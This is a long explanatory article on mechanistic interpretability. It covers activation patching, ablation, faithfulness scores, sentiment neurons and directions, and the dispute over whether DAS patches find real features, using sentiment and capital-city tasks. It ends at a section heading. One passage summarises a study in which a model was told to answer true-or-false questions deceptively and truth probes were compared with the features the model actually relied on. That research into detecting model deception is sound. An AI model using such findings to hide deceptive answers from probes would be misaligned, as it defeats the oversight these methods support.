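# Sentiment and country–capital circuits in language models as tests of mechanistic claims

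## What is a circuit, and why test circuit claims on sentiment and capital cities?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. For language models, the explanation is usually a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that produces one particular behaviour. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) define a circuit more strictly, as the smallest part of the model's computation that behaves on a given task as the whole model does.

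This research often uses two small tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, and linking a country to its capital, such as Albania to Tirana. The correct answers are known, so the considerable doubt that remains is about how the model produces them. Researchers have used both tasks to support claims ranging from "this information is somewhere in the model" to the much stronger "this is how the model does it", and evidence for the weaker claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the stronger one.

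### One prompt through a transformer

Take the prompt "Tirana, the capital of", which Hanna and colleagues gave to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that is tiny by present standards. The right continuation is "Albania". GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. That vector starts a running total at its position in the text, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. Ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation, each layer ℓ performs this sum:

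hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here h is the vector in the stream, Attn is the output of the layer's attention heads, MLP is the output of its feed-forward part, and h′ is the stream after the heads' output is added but before the MLP's is. The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus the output of every component, which is why it makes sense to ask what one component contributes.

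An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. An MLP processes each position separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mostly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

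The final position in the Tirana prompt holds the word "of", whose vector initially contains nothing about Albania. Only attention heads move information between positions, so some head has to bring in something derived from "Tirana". The MLPs at Tirana's position might map the city to its country, and a later head might then carry "Albania" to the final position. Or a head might carry "Tirana" to the final position, where the MLPs turn it into "Albania". The architecture permits both routes and mixtures of them, and the output would be identical.

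Researchers describe such routes by drawing the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs. Since each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, an edge runs from every component to every later one. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and a circuit for the capital-city task is a small subset of them.

### Patching and ablation

The basic experiment uses two prompts that differ in the detail that decides the answer, such as a clean prompt, "Tirana, the capital of", and a corrupted prompt, "Brasilia, the capital of". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The experimenter first runs the clean prompt and saves the internal values, then runs the corrupted prompt and records the output. In the third run, the experimenter uses the corrupted prompt again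 but overwrites one component's value with the saved clean one. If "Albania" becomes more likely relative to "Brazil", that component carried information that distinguishes Tirana from Brasilia. The experimenter repeats the third run for every component of interest.

One can also paste corrupted values into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two imaginary components, A and B, to explain why the two directions can give different results. If the answer needs both, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one does damage. If either is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. So pasting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and pasting corrupted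 values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. A component can therefore matter even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, instead teaches that an unchanged output means the relevant information lay elsewhere.

The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version locates where the model keeps track of the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark. In the Tirana and Brasilia pair, the answer to both prompts is a country, so a component that only marks "the answer should be a country" has nearly the same value in both runs. Patching will miss it, even if the model needs it for the task.

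Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of tracing a difference between prompts. Three methods are common: setting the component's output to zero, setting it to its average over a dataset, or replacing it with its value on another input. (The third is the same operation as pasting corrupted values into a clean run.) Zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output, and using it can push the model into a state that no real text would produce. Using the average is somewhat more principled. A value from another well-chosen prompt tends to disturb the model least, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it in most situations. The choice of method can change which circuit one finds.

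Researchers usually measure the effect with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Albania" minus "Brazil". On the 190 capital-to-country examples of Hanna and colleagues, GPT-2 small scores 6.12 with clean prompts and −6.72 with corrupted ones. A difference of logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so 6.12 means that the right country is about 450 times as probable as the wrong one. The corrupted score is negative because "Brazil" is the right answer to the Brasilia prompt.

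Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to a probability such as that of "Albania". Components add to logits, so a component that adds 2 to a logit adds 2 whatever the others do, but the same 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, depending on where the probability started. The logit difference can still mislead when a patch simply damages the model, which tends to flatten all its scores. The corrupted run starts with a high logit for the wrong answer, so flattening lowers that logit and looks like recovery. Checking the logits for the right and wrong answers separately helps catch this.

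### Faithfulness

Patching one component at a time suggests a circuit. To test the whole circuit at once, experimenters corrupt everything outside it. They run the clean prompt, leave the edges inside the circuit alone, and make every other edge carry the value it had on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit really does the work, the model should still answer "Albania". The score for how well it does so is normalised faithfulness:

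faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the full model's score on clean inputs, b′ its score on corrupted inputs, and m the circuit's score. An invented example: the full model scores b = 4 on clean prompts and b′ = −2 on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores m = 3.1. Then faithfulness is (3.1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 5.1 / 6 = 0.85. The circuit has kept 85% of the distance between the corrupted and the clean score. (It has kept 78% of the clean score itself, which is a different quantity.)

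With the real baselines, b = 6.12 and b′ = −6.72, a faithfulness of 0.85 corresponds to a logit difference of about 4.2, which still clearly favors the right country. But a circuit that favors neither "Albania" nor "Brazil", so that m = 0, scores 0.52. In indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied circuit task, the model must name the person who receives something in a sentence with two names. Hanna and colleagues corrupt the IOI prompt so that the two names become about equally likely. Their corrupted baseline is therefore 0.03, and a circuit that favors neither name scores roughly zero. A faithfulness of 0.6 thus indicates much weaker performance on capitals than on IOI.

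Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some heads push the model away from the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model and score above 1. The corrupted edges also still carry whatever information the two prompts share, including that a country should come next. A small circuit can therefore look self-sufficient partly because the rest of the model is still supplying that information.

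### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a circuit scores well. What has anyone learned? It helps to keep apart four kinds of claim that such experiments invite.

A claim about representation is a claim that the model contains certain information in a certain form, for instance that positive and negative text lie towards opposite ends of one line in activation space (the "sentiment direction"). The usual evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the model's internal values. As a control, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels to see how much worse it does. If it does about as well, the original probe's success reflects its flexibility and not the model's contents.

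Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. As Elhage and colleagues note, what a component writes to the residual stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, so the vector at any position almost inevitably carries some information that no later component reads. For example, a probe at the end of the Tirana prompt might well detect that the text contains a comma, even if that information has no effect on the model's answer, "Albania".

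Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that reads truth from the model's activations. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into thousands of candidate features, they ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that were only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The size of the difference depends on the sample. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them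 on the other, removing shared features flipped 12% of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The probe's weights were still a poor guide to what the model relied on.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected predictions in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the image patches that showed the objects, but patching their activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little.

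A localisation claim is that particular components matter for a behaviour. To test it, researchers need to intervene on those components and compare the damage from ablating the chosen heads with the damage from ablating the same number of random heads. They also need to compare the damage to this task with the damage to others. A component can matter more than its ablation suggests, because in some models backup heads take over when a main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

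Claims about procedure go further and describe the steps that the components carry out. Faithfulness alone cannot establish these steps. A circuit for the Tirana prompt could reach a faithfulness of 0.95 without showing whether the look-up happens at "Tirana" or at "of". To decide between the two routes, researchers need a test on which their predictions differ, such as pasting the head's output into a prompt that asks for the city's river. If the head already carries "Albania", this should push the answer towards "Albania". If it carries only "Tirana", the model should answer with Tirana's river. Causal scrubbing generalises this idea. Researchers replace internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and check that the model's behaviour stays the same.

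A successful intervention can mislead because it may bypass the model's natural computation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a toy example of this, based on work by Makelov and colleagues. Roughly, suppose one internal quantity tracks sentiment but has no effect on the output, while another would affect the output but never varies on ordinary text. Patching along a direction that mixes the two makes the second quantity change with the first, which changes the output in a way that doesn't happen when the model runs without intervention.

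The last kind of claim is uniqueness, meaning that no other explanation fits. It is the hardest to support because the evidence has to rule out every rival explanation, including some that perhaps nobody has thought of. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats circuit claims as claims about cause and effect, and proposes asking which alternative explanations remain compatible with the evidence for each one. There are usually several. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about whether the circuit is unique from uncertainty about whether the algorithm it implements is unique. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that finding a direction that steers the model does not show that the model represents the concept only in that way.

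Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, but they expect a circuit that is also complete, with no important component missing, to be "relatively unique". However, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that no definitive way to check completeness has emerged. The best-known test compares the circuit with the model under many different ablations, but most researchers avoid it because it is complex and takes a lot of computation.

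### The two tasks

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studies sentiment using short film reviews written to a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model should continue with "great" or another word of praise, or with "terrible" if the review uses "horrible" and "hated" instead. The template's two slots draw on 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. In a harder version, one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model must predict how one of them feels, and the logit difference is between "excited" and "nervous". The paper also uses real one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard dataset with human labels, and adds a cue such as "Review Sentiment:" at the end.

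The capital-city task has two forms. Capital-Country is the Tirana prompt, and Country-Capital reverses it, so "Albania, whose capital" should lead to "Tirana". GPT-2 small does about equally well on both, with a clean logit difference of 6.12 on Capital-Country and 6.78 on Country-Capital.

Researchers chose such tasks mainly because small models can do them. A circuit for a task that the model fails would explain very little, and patching takes more compute on larger models. Matched pairs are also easy to write, since swapping one city, or an adjective and a verb, changes the answer but keeps the grammar the same. The answer is a short word known in advance, so experimenters can read the result from the logits at a single position without judging free text.

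These tasks are convenient but limited. The party stories were too hard for all but the largest model the team used, Pythia-2.8b, from a family of open research models. For one of the experiments on real reviews, the researchers kept only phrases that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model classified correctly, which removed 17% of the examples, so the findings describe how the model works when it succeeds.

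Both tasks are simple, but they have little else in common. In a film review, the evidence is in the prompt, spread over several words that agree with one another. Either "incredible" or "enjoyed" can be enough to mark the review as positive, so corrupting only one of them may have little effect, just as breaking one of two interchangeable components may. Sentiment is also a matter of degree, so a review can be lukewarm, and an intervention can move the model part of the way from a positive judgment to a negative one.

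"Albania", by contrast, appears nowhere in the Tirana prompt. It has to come from some association between the two names that the model learned in training and stored in its weights, and a single name in the prompt selects it. There is also no halfway point between Albania and Brazil. The logit difference partly hides this because it compares only two countries, while the model has to retrieve one out of nearly two hundred. A component that registered only that Tirana is in Europe would help "Albania" beat "Brazil" but would not help it beat "Greece".

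## Is sentiment stored in one neuron or along one direction?

The simplest way a model could represent sentiment is as a single number, high for praise and low for complaint. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found what looked like such a number in a language model that was older than GPT-2 and had a different design.

### The sentiment neuron

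The model was a recurrent network, which reads text from left to right and keeps a single running state that it updates at every step. A transformer, by contrast, keeps a separate vector for every position. This network read one byte at a time (about one letter in English), and its state consisted of 4,096 numbers, one for each unit, or neuron. Radford and colleagues trained it only to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews, with no labels showing which reviews were positive. Training on more than 82 million reviews took a month on four graphics processors.

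To see what the state contained, they ran the trained network on labelled reviews and fitted a logistic regression to the final states. This simple classifier multiplies each of a state's 4,096 values by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the review is positive. It classified 91.8% of the sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank correctly. The previous record, 90.2%, was set by an ensemble of 30 models.

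The researchers fitted the classifier with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of dispensable units to zero. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that a closer look led to a single one that tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, the distribution of this unit's final values had two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A classifier that applied a threshold to this value alone was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for one that used the model's whole state. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

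Accuracy is evidence of what can be read from the unit. To find out what the unit does, the researchers fixed it at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews written at +1 praised hammocks and trousers, and those written at −1 complained of broken products and an empty package. Some negative reviews also contained positive sentences. One called the product a great little item before complaining that it was hard to attach to a crib.

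So setting the unit's value can steer what the network writes. But in an ordinary review the value rises and falls with the passage the network has just read, so a constant value is itself unusual. The test does not show whether the network depends on this unit, or on this unit alone, when nobody sets its value.

### What remains without the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that one unit held nearly everything. They took the weights that Radford and colleagues had released and trained three classifiers on each of four datasets. One classifier could use every unit, another only the sentiment neuron, and another every unit except the sentiment neuron. The percentages of correct answers were:

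| Units available to the classifier | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on the treebank accuracy rises slightly. The neuron alone does nearly as well as the whole state on IMDB, the dataset Radford and colleagues used for their comparison. On each of the other datasets, which consist of much shorter texts, it is about 3 points worse. On the treebank, its error rate is 11.5%, compared with 8.2% for the whole state, or about 40% more mistakes.

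Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained a treebank classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of the classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score was in the lower tail of the distribution. They also deleted units one after another, starting with those with the largest weights. Accuracy fell to the sentiment neuron's level only when about 100 units were left, and then collapsed.

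These experiments don't show that identifying a sentiment neuron was a mistake. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model. The neuron still worked normally while the network read each review, and a new classifier then learned to predict sentiment from the other units. Some of those units may have got their information from the neuron, since every unit's next value depends on the whole previous state. Testing whether the network needs the neuron would require disabling it while the network runs and measuring how much the network's predictions get worse. The comparison with random units also gives them an advantage, because a classifier with 100 units has 100 weights to adjust, so it is rather impressive that a single unit comes close.

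Both findings can be true. The neuron is unusually informative, but the same information is also available elsewhere, so the idea that nearly all of it is in one place is wrong.

In a separate experiment on what the final state represents, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every treebank test sentence. The accuracy of the classifier with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. When they averaged the state over the whole text instead of taking its last value, accuracy stayed at about 89% with either word. On full-length IMDB reviews, accuracy held up with one extra word but fell to 50.30% with ten. The final state seems to reflect the sentiment of the latest words more than the sentiment of the whole review. Radford and colleagues had suspected something similar when their classifier did relatively worse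 on long documents.

### Five ways to find a direction

A neuron is one coordinate of a model's state, but a quantity can also be spread over many coordinates. We can read such a quantity by computing the dot product v·a, where a is the model's state vector and v is a vector of length 1. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives the position of a along the direction v. Reading a single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one coordinate and zeros everywhere else. The logistic regression of Radford and colleagues already used a direction, with a heavy weight on one unit.

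There is less reason to expect a single coordinate of a transformer's residual stream to store sentiment. Components read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate all its coordinates and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's outputs, apart from details of normalisation. Tigges and colleagues therefore looked for a direction, and the directions they found were spread over many coordinates.

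They started from their templated film reviews. For each prompt x, they recorded the residual-stream vector at the adjective ("incredible", "horrible") in a given layer. Call this vector aₓ, the set of positive prompts P and the set of negative prompts N. The most direct method is the mean difference, which subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one:

d = (1/|P|) Σₓ∈P aₓ − (1/|N|) Σₓ∈N aₓ

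Clustering with 2-means does without the labels. It divides the vectors into two groups so that each vector lies as close as possible to the centre of its own group. If the centres are c₀ and c₁, the direction is

d = c₁ − c₀

If the two groups match the positive and negative adjectives exactly, this is the same as the mean difference. So if the two methods disagree on the same vectors, the clustering put some adjectives in the wrong group.

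Logistic regression finds the weights w for which

1 / (1 + exp(−w·aₓ))

comes as close as possible to 1 for positive prompts and 0 for negative ones. The direction is w divided by its length. Unlike the mean difference, it can play down coordinates that vary a lot among adjectives of the same sentiment.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also does not use the labels. It finds the unit vector d for which the values d·aₓ vary most. This recovers sentiment only if sentiment is the main way the adjectives' vectors differ, which is plausible when every adjective on the list expresses strong praise or strong condemnation.

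None of these methods looks at what the model goes on to say. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does, by way of directional patching, which is activation patching restricted to one direction. Suppose that a_A is the vector from a positive prompt and a_B the vector at the same place in a negative one. The experimenter runs the negative prompt and replaces a_B with

a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B) v

The new vector has the positive prompt's value along v and is otherwise unchanged. As an invented example in two dimensions, let v = (0.6, 0.8), a_A = (5, 5) and a_B = (1, −2). The positions along v are 7 and −1, so the patch adds 8 times v, or (4.8, 6.4), to a_B, and the result is (5.8, 4.4). Its position along v is now 7, and its position along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −2.

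DAS searches for the direction θ that makes this patch work best. If p is the right next word after a positive review and n the right one after a negative review, it adjusts θ by gradient descent to maximise

Σₓ∈P [logit(p) − logit(n)] + Σₓ∈N [logit(n) − logit(p)]

with all logits taken after a patch along θ. The sum is large when the model's answer follows the sentiment that the patch put in. DAS thus finds a direction that controls the answer, and the other four find directions that describe the vectors.

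### Do the five methods agree?

Tigges and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1. It is 100% for identical directions and 0% for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the mean difference has a similarity of 99.1% with logistic regression and 94.6% with PCA. DAS has a similarity of 87.1% with logistic regression, 86.9% with the mean difference and 79.9% with PCA. The lowest similarity between any two of the five methods is 72.6%, for DAS and 2-means. A random direction has a similarity of at most 2.4% with any of the five, as expected in 768 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

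They conclude from these figures that all five methods give noisy approximations of the same direction. The agreement among the four descriptive methods is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because all four summarise the same set of vectors. If those vectors form two well-separated clusters, all four methods will find the line between them, whatever the clusters represent. For example, if the positive adjectives in the list were also more common words than the negative ones, all four directions would partly reflect word frequency.

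The similarity with DAS is more informative, because DAS had to find a direction that changes the output, but it is also weaker. A cosine of 72.6% corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees, and 53% of the squared length of the 2-means direction lies along the DAS direction. The two are far more similar than would be expected by chance, but calling them "the same direction" overstates the similarity.

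The researchers also tested the directions on ordinary web text from OpenWebText. They took the words and word fragments in the top and bottom 0.1% along each direction and asked GPT-4 to label each one, in its context, as positive, neutral or negative. The labels agreed with the direction in 78% of cases for 2-means, 80% for the mean difference, 81% for PCA, 86% for DAS and 89% for logistic regression. The researchers gave GPT-4's labels only a cursory check. Still, directions fitted to a few dozen adjectives in a single sentence template picked out emotional words at their extremes in varied web text. It is harder for a one-direction account to explain how the model represents everything between the extremes, and what happens to a word like "fail" after "never".

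### Patching along the direction

The evidence so far concerns what one can read from the model. To test whether the direction affects the answer, Tigges and colleagues patched along it in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used toy reviews with adjectives they had left out of the fitting, and real phrases from the treebank, which they had not used for fitting. For the treebank test, they paired positive and negative phrases that had the same number of tokens and that the model already classified correctly, which gave 460 pairs.

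A "flip" is a case in which the patch reverses the model's preference between the positive and the negative answer. The researchers patched one layer at a time and reported the best layer for each method:

| Direction | Toy reviews flipped | Treebank pairs flipped | Change in logit difference, toy | Change in logit difference, treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% | 109.8% | 47.0% |
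| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% | 110.4% | 42.8% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% | 110.2% | 35.9% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% | 73.9% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| 2-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 67.2% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 62.7% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The toy results probably come from a small test, so they are less decisive than they look. Every flip rate in that column is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests that the test used 22 prompts or some multiple of 22. If it used 22, the drop from 100.0% to 95.5% comes from one prompt.

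The treebank figures are stronger evidence. DAS flipped about 246 of the 460 pairs and the random direction about 3, so a single direction, learned from a handful of stock sentences, controls the model's sentiment output on roughly half of the real phrases. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the output, but much weaker evidence that sentiment is represented only along that direction, since the other half did not flip.

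The descriptive methods are much less effective. Even the best of them flips only 17.4% of the treebank pairs, a third of what DAS achieves. The gap is smaller for the logit difference, which logistic regression shifts by 30.8% and DAS by 47.0%. These patches often seem to push the model in the right direction but not far enough to change its answer, and counting flips misses such partial effects.

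Tigges and colleagues also effectively repeated the 2017 generation test. They gave a model the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added a multiple of the sentiment direction to the residual stream in the first layer while the model wrote the rest. As they made the multiple more negative, the continuations became steadily more negative and remained fairly coherent. They treat the result with some caution because adding a large vector, like zero ablation, can push the model into an unnatural state. Holding a neuron at −1 carries the same risk. Patching carries less risk, although the inserted value and the rest of the vector may still form a combination that doesn't normally occur in the model.

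### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

DAS selects a direction because patching along it changes the answer, so citing that change as proof that the model uses the direction is partly circular. Testing on fresh data, such as the treebank, protects against directions that work only on the training prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a different failure in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, where the patch works reliably on new prompts but through a route the model doesn't normally use.

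The earlier example of a patch that mixes two internal quantities comes from their work. In symbols, the misleading direction is

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

where the disconnected part varies with the feature but cannot affect the output, and the dormant part could affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Normally, only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value h₁ also copies the input, but its output weight is 0, and h₂ would affect the output if it were not always 0. Suppose we run the network on x = 1, where h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in the value from x = 5 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The positions along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds their difference, 4/√2, times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output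 is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The network now outputs what it would for x = 5, even though h₃ is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, in which the model names the recipient. They ran DAS on the hidden values of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. This MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. Patching along the direction DAS found cut the logit difference by 46.7%. Removing the disconnected part of the direction shrank the cut to 13.5%, and patching the entire MLP raised the logit difference by 8%. The researchers even found directions with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is evidence against the idea that DAS was uncovering something the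 MLP had learned.

In the residual stream after the same layer, by contrast, patching along the direction DAS found reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the main later heads cannot read, and patching the whole vector gave 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues attribute the contrast to the stream's position in the architecture. The stream carries information around an MLP, so a patch inside the MLP can add a new signal while leaving the old one intact. No information at a given position can bypass the stream itself. They therefore recommend running DAS in the residual stream and supporting its results with tests other than the change in the final answer.

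### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a model's vectors will normally vary in some directions that the next set of weights ignores, because nothing in training prevents it. A genuine representation can therefore have a large disconnected part too, so finding one does not show that the representation is an illusion.

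Their main example applies the removal test to h₃, the direction in the toy network that everyone agrees is genuine. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect. By the standard that Makelov and colleagues applied to the MLP, the genuine direction looks like an illusion.

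This result depends on a choice of scale. Wu and colleagues leave the remainder at its shortened length, but the patching formula assumes a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the remainder is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the same patch turns the hidden values into (1, 1.6, 1.8) and gives an output of exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it makes it smaller.) However, the deliberately misleading direction has the same rescaled remainder, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the genuine one keeps. Neither version of the removal test can therefore tell a genuine direction from a misleading one in this network. Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot define an illusion, even if their own figure is not the best argument for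 this.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in a small logit difference may leave every answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments on facts, such as making a model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, because Makelov and colleagues trained each DAS direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction need not represent anything more than "give the other prompt's answer".

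The two groups disagree more about what to call the behavior they see in GPT-2 than about the behavior itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got results similar to the original. Patching along the DAS direction had the intended effect on the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and about 4% in the MLP.

### Is the sentiment direction a false positive?

Tigges and colleagues searched for sentiment in the residual stream, where this kind of false positive is least likely. They were aware of the problem and list overfitting and unnatural activations among the dangers of DAS. Tigges's co-authors include both Nanda and Geiger, who were on opposite sides of the later dispute.

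The mean difference is a stronger defence. A dormant direction has, by definition, about the same value on positive and negative prompts. Subtracting the average negative vector from the average positive one cancels it, so the mean difference has almost no dormant part, at least on the prompts used to compute it. It may contain disconnected parts, which can exaggerate a patch's effect, but whatever the patch changes does differ between positive and negative text. Patching along the mean difference flipped 17.4% of the treebank pairs, compared with 0.6% for a random direction, and that part of the effect is hard to explain as an artefact of optimisation.

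The gap between 17.4% and 53.5% has two possible explanations. DAS may do better because it concentrates on the parts of the sentiment signal that later components read, while the mean difference mixes in parts that those components ignore. Or DAS may have picked up some dormant directions that help to push the answer. Neither the flip rates nor the cosine similarity of 86.9% between the two directions can settle which explanation is right. The similarity comes from a different model and is low enough to allow a substantial dormant component. One could test for such a component directly by measuring how much the separate parts of the DAS direction vary between positive and negative reviews when the model runs without intervention.

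The two- and three-dimensional versions of DAS, which patch a plane or a three-dimensional space instead of a line, seem to overfit. A plane can always include the best line, so adding dimensions should not worsen the fit to the training prompts. On toy reviews, the change in logit difference stayed at about 110%. On the treebank, however, the flip rate fell from 53.5% to 49.0% and then to 39.4%. With 460 pairs, each rate has a standard error of a little over 2 points, so the first drop could be mostly noise, but the fall to 39.4% is too large for that. The additional dimensions apparently captured peculiarities of the toy template. These results don't show that sentiment has only one dimension, because a second dimension that matters for real reviews might never show up in a template where every review is either strongly positive or strongly negative.

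### Middle layers and other models

When Tigges and colleagues fitted a direction to toy reviews in each layer and tested it on the treebank, it transferred best near the middle of the model. If the direction only recorded which words are positive, one might expect it to work best in the first layer, where the vectors are still close to those of the individual words. They speculate that the model forms more abstract concepts in its middle layers. Patching may also have less effect in early and late layers, because later computation can alter an early patch and few components remain to act on a late one.

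*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to extend the search for sentiment and emotion to Llama, Meta's family of open models. Layer-by-layer probing shows only where sentiment is easiest to read. If probing and patching picked out the same layers of the same model, the evidence for those layers would be stronger than evidence from either method alone.

Sentiment may also not follow a straight line exactly. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (*Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, 2026) tested a method that scores a text's sentiment by its position along one vector. They found that the method carries over well to new settings, but that its assumption of linearity holds only approximately. If sentiment follows a curve, a straight line between "incredible" and "horrible" will be most accurate near its ends and least accurate for the lukewarm reviews in between.

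## What does a single sentiment direction leave out?

The sentiment direction summarises how positive text differs from negative text across many examples. An individual text also has a subject, a tone and an intended reader, and a word such as "never" can reverse the sentiment of the words after it. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference between a positive text and a matching negative one lies along the sentiment direction.

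### The same event in eight styles

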